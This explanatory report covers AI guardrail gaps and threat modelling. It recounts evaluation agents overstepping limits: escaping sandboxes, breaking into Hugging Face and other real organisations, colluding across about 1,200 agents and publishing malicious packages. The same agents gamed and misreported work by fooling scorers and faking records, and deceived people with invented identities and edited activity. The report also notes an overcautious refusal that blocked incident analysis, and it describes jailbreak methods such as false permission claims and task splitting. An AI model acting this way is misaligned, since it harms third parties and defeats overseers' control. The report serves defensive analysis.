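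The attackers got past Claude's safety features by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. The guardrails depended on detecting the attackers' purpose from their messages, which didn't reveal it. Genuine security testers make similar requests, and the two are rarely distinguishable from the text alone.

The trick works on more than one company's model. According to a Google Cloud post, hackers often give Gemini the role of a security expert. One group, UNC2814, told it to act as a senior security auditor while they looked for flaws in the firmware of devices such as TP-Link's.

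After discovering the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. So account monitoring detected a campaign that the model's refusals had not stopped, but only after the group had targeted dozens of organisations. Anthropic also warned that attackers could misuse other companies' models in the same way.

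The case is relevant to Anthropic's earlier argument that the strongest states would gain little from its models, although that argument concerned weapons of mass destruction and stolen weights, while GTG-1002 used the ordinary product for hacking. The group was state-sponsored and presumably had other tools, yet it chose a commercial chatbot for most of an operation. That is some evidence that the model was worth using, but it does not show how much the group gained, since the group may partly have been trying out a new method.

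The figure of 80% to 90% warrants caution because it comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own product and depends on what one counts. A person who chooses the targets and decides when to go further may perform few of the steps but make most of the important decisions. The attribution to China also comes from Anthropic.

### What hackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt histories and other files it had recovered from hackers' machines that ran AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers ranged across all skill levels and used mostly closed models (those available only through their developers' services) to develop attacks and find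 exploitable flaws.

Hackers in the logs Talos examined usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes the typical claim as "I'm allowed to do this". Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other extensive evasion. Some hackers also split malicious projects across several sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Talos concluded that guardrails gave little protection on any of the models and platforms it examined, even when the guardrails were triggered.

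So task splitting, which researchers had mostly studied in experiments, also occurs in practice. The false claims of permission are perhaps more important for people who design tests. The hackers in these logs seldom needed anything as elaborate as the jailbreaks FAR.AI tested, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda's experiment with neutrally worded requests had suggested something similar. A test set containing only openly criminal requests and cleverly disguised ones could miss a hacker who writes like an employee doing their job.

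Talos calls AI a "force multiplier" for these hackers. The logs support the weaker claim that the hackers got help they wanted. The logs do not show how much AI added to the hackers' abilities, because they contain no evidence of what the same people could have done without it.

Another set of logs raises a problem for account monitoring. In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, investigators traced one intruder's copy of Claude's coding agent to a software developer, who had used it for website design and other harmless projects. Hackers had broken into the developer's rented server in February 2026. If the stolen copy was still logged in to the developer's account, the hackers' activity would have appeared to Anthropic's monitors under an established account with months of innocent work. Stricter limits on new accounts are one of the few defences that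 can help against unlinkable attackers, but they would not have stopped the hackers in that case. The investigators also doubted that people, let alone language models, could reliably tell authorised security testing from real hacking.

### Whether blocked attackers go elsewhere

The example with two attack routes showed that a guardrail's value depends on how many attackers switch when it blocks them. They could switch to another company's model or download one and run it themselves. The logs contain some hints about this but no figure for the share who switch.

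The hackers in *Captured Logs* used both Claude and Codex, which come from rival companies, but this doesn't prove that they switched models because one refused a request. They might have preferred each for different work, or used whatever they found on the machines they broke into.

Cisco Talos has also claimed that attackers freely use unconstrained models while guardrails slow defenders down. This fits poorly with its own logs, which came mostly from closed commercial models, though different attackers may use different kinds of models. But if hackers can get help from the best commercial models by falsely claiming permission, many have little reason to switch to a weaker model that they must run themselves. Stronger guardrails could change that, so a low rate of switching today would not show that few attackers would switch after guardrails improve.

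A better-documented example involves a defender, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, the company was investigating a break-in when its main cloud-based model refused to analyse the evidence. Talos reports that the refusal delayed the company's response. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anyone can download GLM models, so an attacker could also switch to one after another model refused a request.

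The refusal was also a harmful false positive. Evidence of an attack contains malicious code and commands, so a guardrail that screens for such material may block the victim as well as the intruder. Meanwhile, the hackers in Talos's logs were getting help by claiming they were authorized to receive it.

### Attackers missing from the records

Talos could study only hackers who had left their logs where others could find them. Careful hackers are less likely to do that, and they may also be the ones who use sophisticated jailbreaks.

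Suppose that 80 of 100 hackers are careless and 20 are careful, and that 10% of the careless ones expose their logs but only 1% of the careful ones do. On average, researchers would find logs from 8 careless hackers and 0.2 careful ones, so about 98% of the hackers in their collection would be careless, compared with 80% of all hackers. The absence of sophisticated evasion in Talos's collection is therefore weak evidence that such evasion is rare.

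The bias can also make guardrails look worse than they are. A beginner who gave up after a refusal on the first day would leave little evidence, while someone who got useful answers would produce months of logs. Logs from commercial coding tools would also reveal little about hackers who use only private models.

Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 has a different bias, because the company can describe only campaigns it detected on its own service. The account omits groups that never aroused suspicion and groups that left for a competitor. Company reports and exposed logs can prove that attackers use a particular gap, but not how many attackers use it or what fraction the guardrails stop.

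### An evaluation that led to a break-in

The intruder that Hugging Face was investigating in July turned out to be a large group of OpenAI's AI agents taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test is meant to measure how much a model could help someone hack, so OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents away from the internet.

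Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that was running with reduced safeguards.

The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and broke into the company's production systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran commands on 41 of its server processes, downloaded four private code repositories, and read some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative control in several parts of the network.

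OpenAI had designed its controls to prevent unauthorised network activity and track what models did online. It says these controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach a shared internal service that was connected to it. OpenAI had also meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

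Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

### The warnings that OpenAI received

The behaviour began before July. In May, an agent in training was given a task that needed files from the internet, but it was not allowed to go online. It tried anyway and failed. Other agents soon began leaving each other notes, and by late May some had reached the internet. The table shows when OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems detected a problem.

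| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages, as well as forbidden internet access | Similar activity continued in June |
| June 27 | A security tool detected probing inside the research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrative control of a shared service | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
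| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the same kind of service | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on July 20, found evidence linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on the warning signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

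On June 27, staff correctly attributed the alert to a hacking test. People expect hacking during such a test, so this explanation may have made the alert seem less serious. Someone who considered the agents themselves a threat would have taken the alert more seriously, because the agents were supposed to attack only the test's target.

In early July, staff repaired the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were cooperating or why that mattered. Tests resumed on July 7, and the agents set up a new way to communicate on July 8.

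Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. Agents were separately attacking OpenAI's own systems, and an alert triggered by that activity finally revealed the connection.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion. They found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was a lesser goal. If this finding is right, keeping the answers out of reach would not have removed the main reason for the agents' behavior.

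Faulty tasks were an important cause. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, which was not planned. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when they had more time to work.

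The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without carrying out the intended attack. But they had read that the scorer would check how they got it, so they worked on making a false success look genuine. Much of what they did, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this check. OpenAI had never switched it on, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting what they had.

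The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They joined the attack anyway, partly to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% took part.

An agent can cause this kind of incident without malice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do, with some caution (Fortune, 2026). As a threat actor, it closely resembles the shortcut-taking agent in PropensityBench.

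OpenAI's review of earlier training suggests how the agents may have learned to do this. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents also increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

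Both accounts of the incident depend on data from OpenAI. OpenAI also set the scope of the outside investigation, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards were effective. The company could remove non-public information from the published version, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. At least 96 of them contained false records that agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The false records the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would be harder to spot. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had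 misled them.

### Three more break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The earliest incident happened in April.

Each model was playing a capture-the-flag game, in which it had to break into another machine on a network and find hidden information. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models had been told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the internet available, and models looking for the fictional target found real ones.

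bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes how they behaved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour that it was available.
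- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was genuine.

Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products. PBS News reports that two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic might not have noticed them either if the events at OpenAI had not led it to look. Its review began on July 23, about three months after the earliest incident.

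Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is only partly reassuring, because the total includes both runs in which a model had a real opportunity to do damage and runs in which it may never have accessed the internet. Anthropic would need to count those opportunities to know how often its models took them.

### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month, while testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

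Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The two models' rates can't be compared fairly because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one of them to approve the code, using several invented identities. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also sent harmful files and deceptive messages to real people, and planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find.

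AISI found no harm, but it considers some of what happened a close call because alert people, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it. A security alert exposed the activity on July 28, three days after it started, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not break out of their isolated environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers, and had assumed that the agents would not use the connection to target real people. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

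Evidence from outside the companies is hard to reconcile with the idea that these incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, a possibility that Pinsent Masons reports some commentators raised. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and GitHub, the software-sharing site where AISI's agents did much of their work, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

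### Misconfiguration or an incomplete threat model

These incidents may have happened because people made ordinary mistakes in setting up tests. Or they may have happened because the tests had a threat model in which only a human user could be dangerous, so nobody prepared properly for what the AI model might do. Differences among the three cases help to separate these explanations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
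|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Left on by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Limits stated to the agents | Use only the specified flaw | Told that the exercise was simulated and offline | No explicit limits on how to use the internet |
| Discovery | Alert in July, after several earlier warnings | Review of old records | Alert during the tests |

Misconfiguration best explains Anthropic's incidents. If the test environment had matched its description, Claude could not have reached any real organisation. A model that has been told everything is simulated may also have no reason to think it is harming anyone. But when the three models met signs that a target was real, one stopped and another carried on, so the model's conduct also affected how much damage followed. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often a model would stop.

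AISI's case is harder to explain this way, because its internet connection worked as intended. Some of its instructions contained mistakes that led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, and clearer instructions might have helped. However, OpenAI's agents had an explicit rule and spent days trying to get round it, which suggests that clearer instructions would not have been enough.

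The organisations had given some thought to the danger from AI systems. OpenAI put its agents in an isolated environment, and Anthropic had written about models that might sabotage its work. METR had documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the hacking tests relied on agents being less capable, persistent or cooperative than they were. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and AISI has admitted that its risk judgment was outdated. Both had included the agent in their threat models but underestimated it.

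The guardrails in public products might well have prevented much of this, even though their designers were thinking mainly of malicious users. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its coding product, Codex. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked its models' behaviour too.

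The companies reported these findings themselves, after the incidents. An agent blocked by a working guardrail might have tried another approach, as the agents at OpenAI did whenever something else blocked them. Still, the results suggest that the tests were more exposed than the products. Evaluators had removed the guardrails to find out what a malicious user could achieve without them. That was a sensible method, but it left containment and monitoring as the only protection against a capable agent with a difficult goal.

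OpenAI's repairs in early July are the closest thing to a direct test of the two readings. Staff treated the compromised service as a security fault. They fixed the flaw, removed a shared login from new work and restarted with a clean copy of the service. Within about two days, agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet. After July 20, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from these environments and removed the service. Better engineering could probably have prevented the break-in, but only if the engineers had expected agents to look for a way out.

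## Whether broader threat modelling is feasible

After listing a possible attacker, developers still have to test what that attacker could achieve and then defend against it, as OpenAI and AISI found with their own agents. Listing threats mostly takes experts' time. Testing can take months, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices did, and defences can inconvenience legitimate customers.

### Methods for listing threats

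Security engineers often draw an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it underneath. Suppose the goal is to use a model without its guardrails. The branches are jailbreaking the model, stealing its weights, and taking over an account the developer has exempted from the classifiers. Stealing the weights branches again into breaking in from outside and bribing an employee. Engineers can then estimate what each route costs. If a jailbreak costs $20,000 and a bribe costs $200,000, a guardrail that raises the cost of a jailbreak to $1 million makes bribery the cheaper option. Engineers can therefore use the tree to see where attackers may go next.

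Engineers can use existing catalogues of attacks to build a threat model instead of starting from scratch. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one called ATT&CK, which lists techniques that hackers use against computer networks. Its companion, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and tampering with training data. Both are more useful for known techniques than for new ones.

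To test how well the ATT&CK framework describes hackers who use AI, Anthropic mapped onto it the activity of 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of these accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The least skilled hackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques no longer distinguished them well. The stage of the attack at which they used AI was often more informative. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. The sample included only hackers whom Anthropic had caught and could study in detail.

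AI companies also use threat modelling to decide which dangers belong in their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might contribute to it, or start from a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The Forum recommends doing both. It considers these policies most valuable for risks with four features:

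- The model adds to what existing tools can do.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, such as many deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could happen very quickly or be impossible to reverse.

These criteria are meant to keep the list short. Ordinary fraud, for example, might fail the second criterion even if it happened every day. In its draft guideline on misuse, NIST also asks developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model and to measure the risk before release, but it too focuses on serious harms.

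Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule for exclusions in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation SaferAI. Developers could leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they would have to document the reason. Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of the strongest states might not have met that standard, because it rested partly on a prediction that further testing was supposed to confirm.

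Campos and colleagues also recommend red-teaming without a fixed list of dangers, to find threats that nobody has thought of. Their example is a model that can read very long documents. Developers who consider only what the model learned in training could miss that a user might supply the dangerous knowledge in a document and have the model help apply it.

### Putting numbers on a threat

Nuclear and aviation engineers go further and estimate how likely each path to an accident is. They use event trees, which work forward from a first fault to its consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes. Campos and colleagues propose similar models for AI. A developer, or preferably a regulator, would first set a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

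Suppose 20 groups a year try to do this with a model's help. Each has a 10% chance of getting past the guardrails and, if it does, a 5% chance of completing the attack. Each group then has a 0.5% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. If a stronger model doubled the chance of completing the attack, the annual risk would rise to about 18%. To bring it back below 10%, the developer would have to cut the chance of getting past the guardrails to about 5%. Developers can use this calculation to set a specific requirement for the guardrails based on a test of the model's ability, rather than making a general promise of strong protection.

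However, the result is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. Aviation engineers have records of how often parts fail, but the Forum acknowledges that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative and that any numbers often come from expert opinion. The 9.5% is therefore not a measurement, though the calculation can still show which estimate affects the result most.

### Twelve combinations of attacker and access

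Listing threats is different from testing for them. For example, a hypothetical company plans to release an AI assistant that can read web pages and use tools. Its staff consider four kinds of attacker and three kinds of access, and write down one plausible threat for each combination.

| | Ordinary account | Text that the model reads | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Asks for help making a weapon | Hides a mischievous instruction on a web page | *Struck out: could not steal them* |
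| Criminal gang | Gets help writing malware | Plants instructions that steal customers' files | Steals the model and sells it |
| State | Poses as a security firm to spy on companies | Plants instructions for officials' AI assistants | Steals the model and runs it privately |
| Employee | *Struck out: has better access already* | Plants instructions in the company's own documents | Copies the model and publishes it |

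The staff strike out two combinations as implausible and rank the other ten. They guess how likely each threat is to cause a serious incident within a year and how much harm it would do, then multiply the two. They also estimate how many weeks a proper test would take.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Harm, in points | Expected harm | Weeks to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang, account | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 4 |
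| Amateur, account | 1% | 400 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Gang, planted text | 40% | 8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| State, account | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | 6 |
| State, weights | 3% | 80 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Employee, weights | 1% | 150 | 1.5 | 8 |
| State, planted text | 10% | 12 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Gang, weights | 1% | 80 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Employee, planted text | 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Amateur, planted text | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |

Testing all ten threats would take 57 weeks, but the company can afford only 20. If it works down the list, it can test the top four, which account for about 70% of the expected harm. It would not test any scenario in which someone steals the weights. An outsider who saw only the finished tests would not know that the company had considered theft but lacked the money to test it.

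The ranking is also fragile. If the chance that a state steals the weights were 9% instead of 3%, that threat would move from fifth place to first. Testing for it would take half the budget and force the company to drop its tests of gangs that plant text and of states with accounts. An error that large is easy to make, because even the experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about what strong attackers could do.

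The number of combinations grows quickly as the lists get longer. Adding the AI system as a fifth type of attacker gives 15, and separating five kinds of harm raises that to 75. Even then, a state that recruits an employee doesn't fit neatly into one type. But defences don't have to multiply at the same rate, because one measure can work against several types of attacker. Stronger protection for the model weights, for example, works to some extent against gangs, states and employees.

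### Tests lag behind lists

Writing a safety test does not ensure that anyone runs it. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers or researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Some of the other 90 may have been poor or out of date, so not every unused test necessarily left a blind spot.

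Companies can agree on a threat and still find it hard to measure. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, names advanced hacking as a key risk in its safety policy. Yet the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes both setting thresholds for this risk and developing protections against it as challenging.

Broad testing has since become more practical where it can be automated. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, covers nine areas of risk with 17 benchmarks and had published 78 reports on models by November 2026. Some of its tests involve a human attacker, and another measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so they do not end up in training data.

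But a published score can understate the danger from a persistent attacker. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%, and an attacker can try many times.

Tests that need rare specialists are harder to expand, because evaluators cannot hire many more virologists or former intelligence officers as the list of threats grows. Another obstacle is secrecy about what states can do and which threats developers have prioritised.

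### Specialised guardrails for different threats

A developer that knows about a gap can try to train a guardrail to cover it. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this. They combined nine datasets into one of 32,460 examples, covering 15 kinds of harm, including hate speech, hacking and agents breaking their rules. When three AI models disagreed about how to label an example, people chose the label.

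One approach is to retrain a single guardrail on every type of threat. Another, RouteGuard, uses a small model to direct each request to one or more of five specialist guardrails. Developers can add a specialist for a new threat without retraining the others.

The table shows how well guardrails identified which kinds of harm were present, before and after retraining. The F1 score falls when a guardrail misses a harm or reports one that isn't there, and a perfect score is 100. The last two columns show how often the guardrail correctly judged an example safe or unsafe.

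| Guardrail | Category score before | Category score after | Safe or unsafe, before | Safe or unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.9 | 68.8 | 70.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 26.6 | 70.5 | 76.1% | 89.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 40.8 | 69.7 | 63.7% | 88.6% |
| RouteGuard | Not applicable | 71.0 | Not applicable | 89.2% |

The low category scores before retraining exaggerate the blind spots, because the guardrails had learned different lists of harms and could recognise a dangerous request but put it in the wrong category. The improvement in telling safe from unsafe, which is still large, is a fairer measure of what retraining achieved. RouteGuard's advantage over the best retrained guardrail was tiny.

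The gains were much smaller on two collections that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training. RouteGuard's category score was 30.4, compared with 28.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 19.2 for Qwen3Guard. Even a guardrail trained on all 15 harms can do badly when examples of them come from an unfamiliar source. A developer who tested the guardrail only on examples like its training data would have missed this.

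RouteGuard's main benefit appeared when the researchers introduced the threats one group at a time. Single guardrails became worse at identifying earlier threats as they were trained on new ones, while RouteGuard largely kept its ability. But RouteGuard is not completely modular, because each addition also required retraining the model that directs requests, using a sample of examples from all the groups. If that model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the request never reaches a specialist.

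### Six threats that a deployed guardrail missed

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has tried continual updating in a commercial product. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it works:

1. Staff or software notice a threat that the guardrail handles badly, and staff confirm it and collect at least 30 examples.
2. AI models write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless.
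3. Another program checks them and keeps mainly those that the current guardrail gets wrong or finds difficult.
4. The company retrains the guardrail on old and new examples, tests it, and releases it if the scores are high enough.

The study follows six updates to the version Sangfor released in March 2026. Three dealt with new ways of disguising a request, and three with subjects the guardrail had not learned to treat as harmful. Scores are again F1.

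| Threat | March version | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about who owns a territory | 21.6 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised with mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 |

Later updates did little damage to earlier ones. The gambling score, for instance, fell from 98.6 just after the gambling update to 98.2 at the end. Scores on five of six public benchmarks for general safety ended slightly higher than they began. The sixth fell from 77.0 to 73.8 after the gambling update and recovered to 76.8.

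Covering a new threat can also reduce false positives. The March version already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests, but it blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones in the same test. The update cut this false positive rate to 1.7%. For gambling, the update raised the share of harmful requests caught from 42.6% to 98.9% while also blocking fewer harmless ones.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by Sangfor's old method. The company says it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats this way in two months. The exception was an attack in a language for which AI models write poor training examples, so staff had to take over.

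This is good evidence that a company can close known gaps quickly, but Sangfor was testing its own product, mostly on its own customers' traffic, and it chose which six of the 15 threats to report in detail. The results are more credible because Ming and colleagues released their test sets, and because the guardrail also improved on three attacks they reproduced from other researchers' work. Comparisons with rival guardrails are less convincing, because other companies may not have designed theirs to block everything that breaks Chinese content rules, such as a false claim about territory.

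The method's automatic search for unfamiliar subjects detects only groups of at least 30 similar conversations, so it would miss an expert who asks one unusual question. The method also handles only single requests or exchanges, not the long conversations in which other guardrails performed worst. And it usually depends on somebody having already noticed an attack, which may be too late if one success could cause a catastrophe.

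### What wider protection costs

Adding guardrails blocks more harmless requests. If 15 classifiers each wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block about 7.2%. The total would be lower if they tended to make the same mistakes.

Classifiers also use computing power. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reported in February 2025 that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals by less than one percentage point but raised computing costs by nearly 24%. Those figures come from Anthropic and are now old, so current costs could be quite different.

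When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it widened the safety margin in its hacking classifiers, deliberately blocking many more probably harmless requests than in any earlier release (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

The effect of a larger margin depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. With a small margin, it catches 90 of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. With a larger margin, it catches 98 and blocks 4%, or about 40,000. The larger margin therefore blocks about 3,750 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests could help someone shut down a power grid, but not if they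 would produce a slightly better phishing email.

Even the larger margin did not prevent a bypass. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they simply asked the model to fix some code. The US government imposed export controls on June 12 after learning of this, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

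Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the gap was real but not exploitable, because it gave attackers nothing new. Techzine also considered the bypass minor, though it noted that it knew little about the details. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. As a result, users doing routine programming now have harmless requests blocked more often.

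When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. This makes false positives less disruptive, but it also makes Fable 5 difficult for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards affected the test. A stricter guardrail can therefore create a different blind spot by preventing independent evaluators from measuring the model itself.

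Users also need to know when a guardrail has triggered so that they can report false positives. Fable 5 originally had hidden restrictions on requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that hiding them had been the wrong tradeoff, apologised and said it would make them visible.

Developers can later reduce how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that led the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than it had at launch. Starting with a wide safety margin and narrowing it is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, as long as the developer also checks whether harmful requests begin to get through.

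### A severity scale for jailbreaks

If developers cannot close every gap at once, they need a way to decide which ones to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks related to hacking, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft uses four measures, which Anthropic calls axes:

| Axis | Question |
|---|---|
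| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? |
| Breadth | How many different harmful tasks does it work on? |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique? |

These questions closely match the conditions for an exploitable blind spot. Capability gain covers what the gap adds to existing tools. Discoverability and ease of weaponization help show whether anyone could find and use it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated only informational, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, evaluators add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower.

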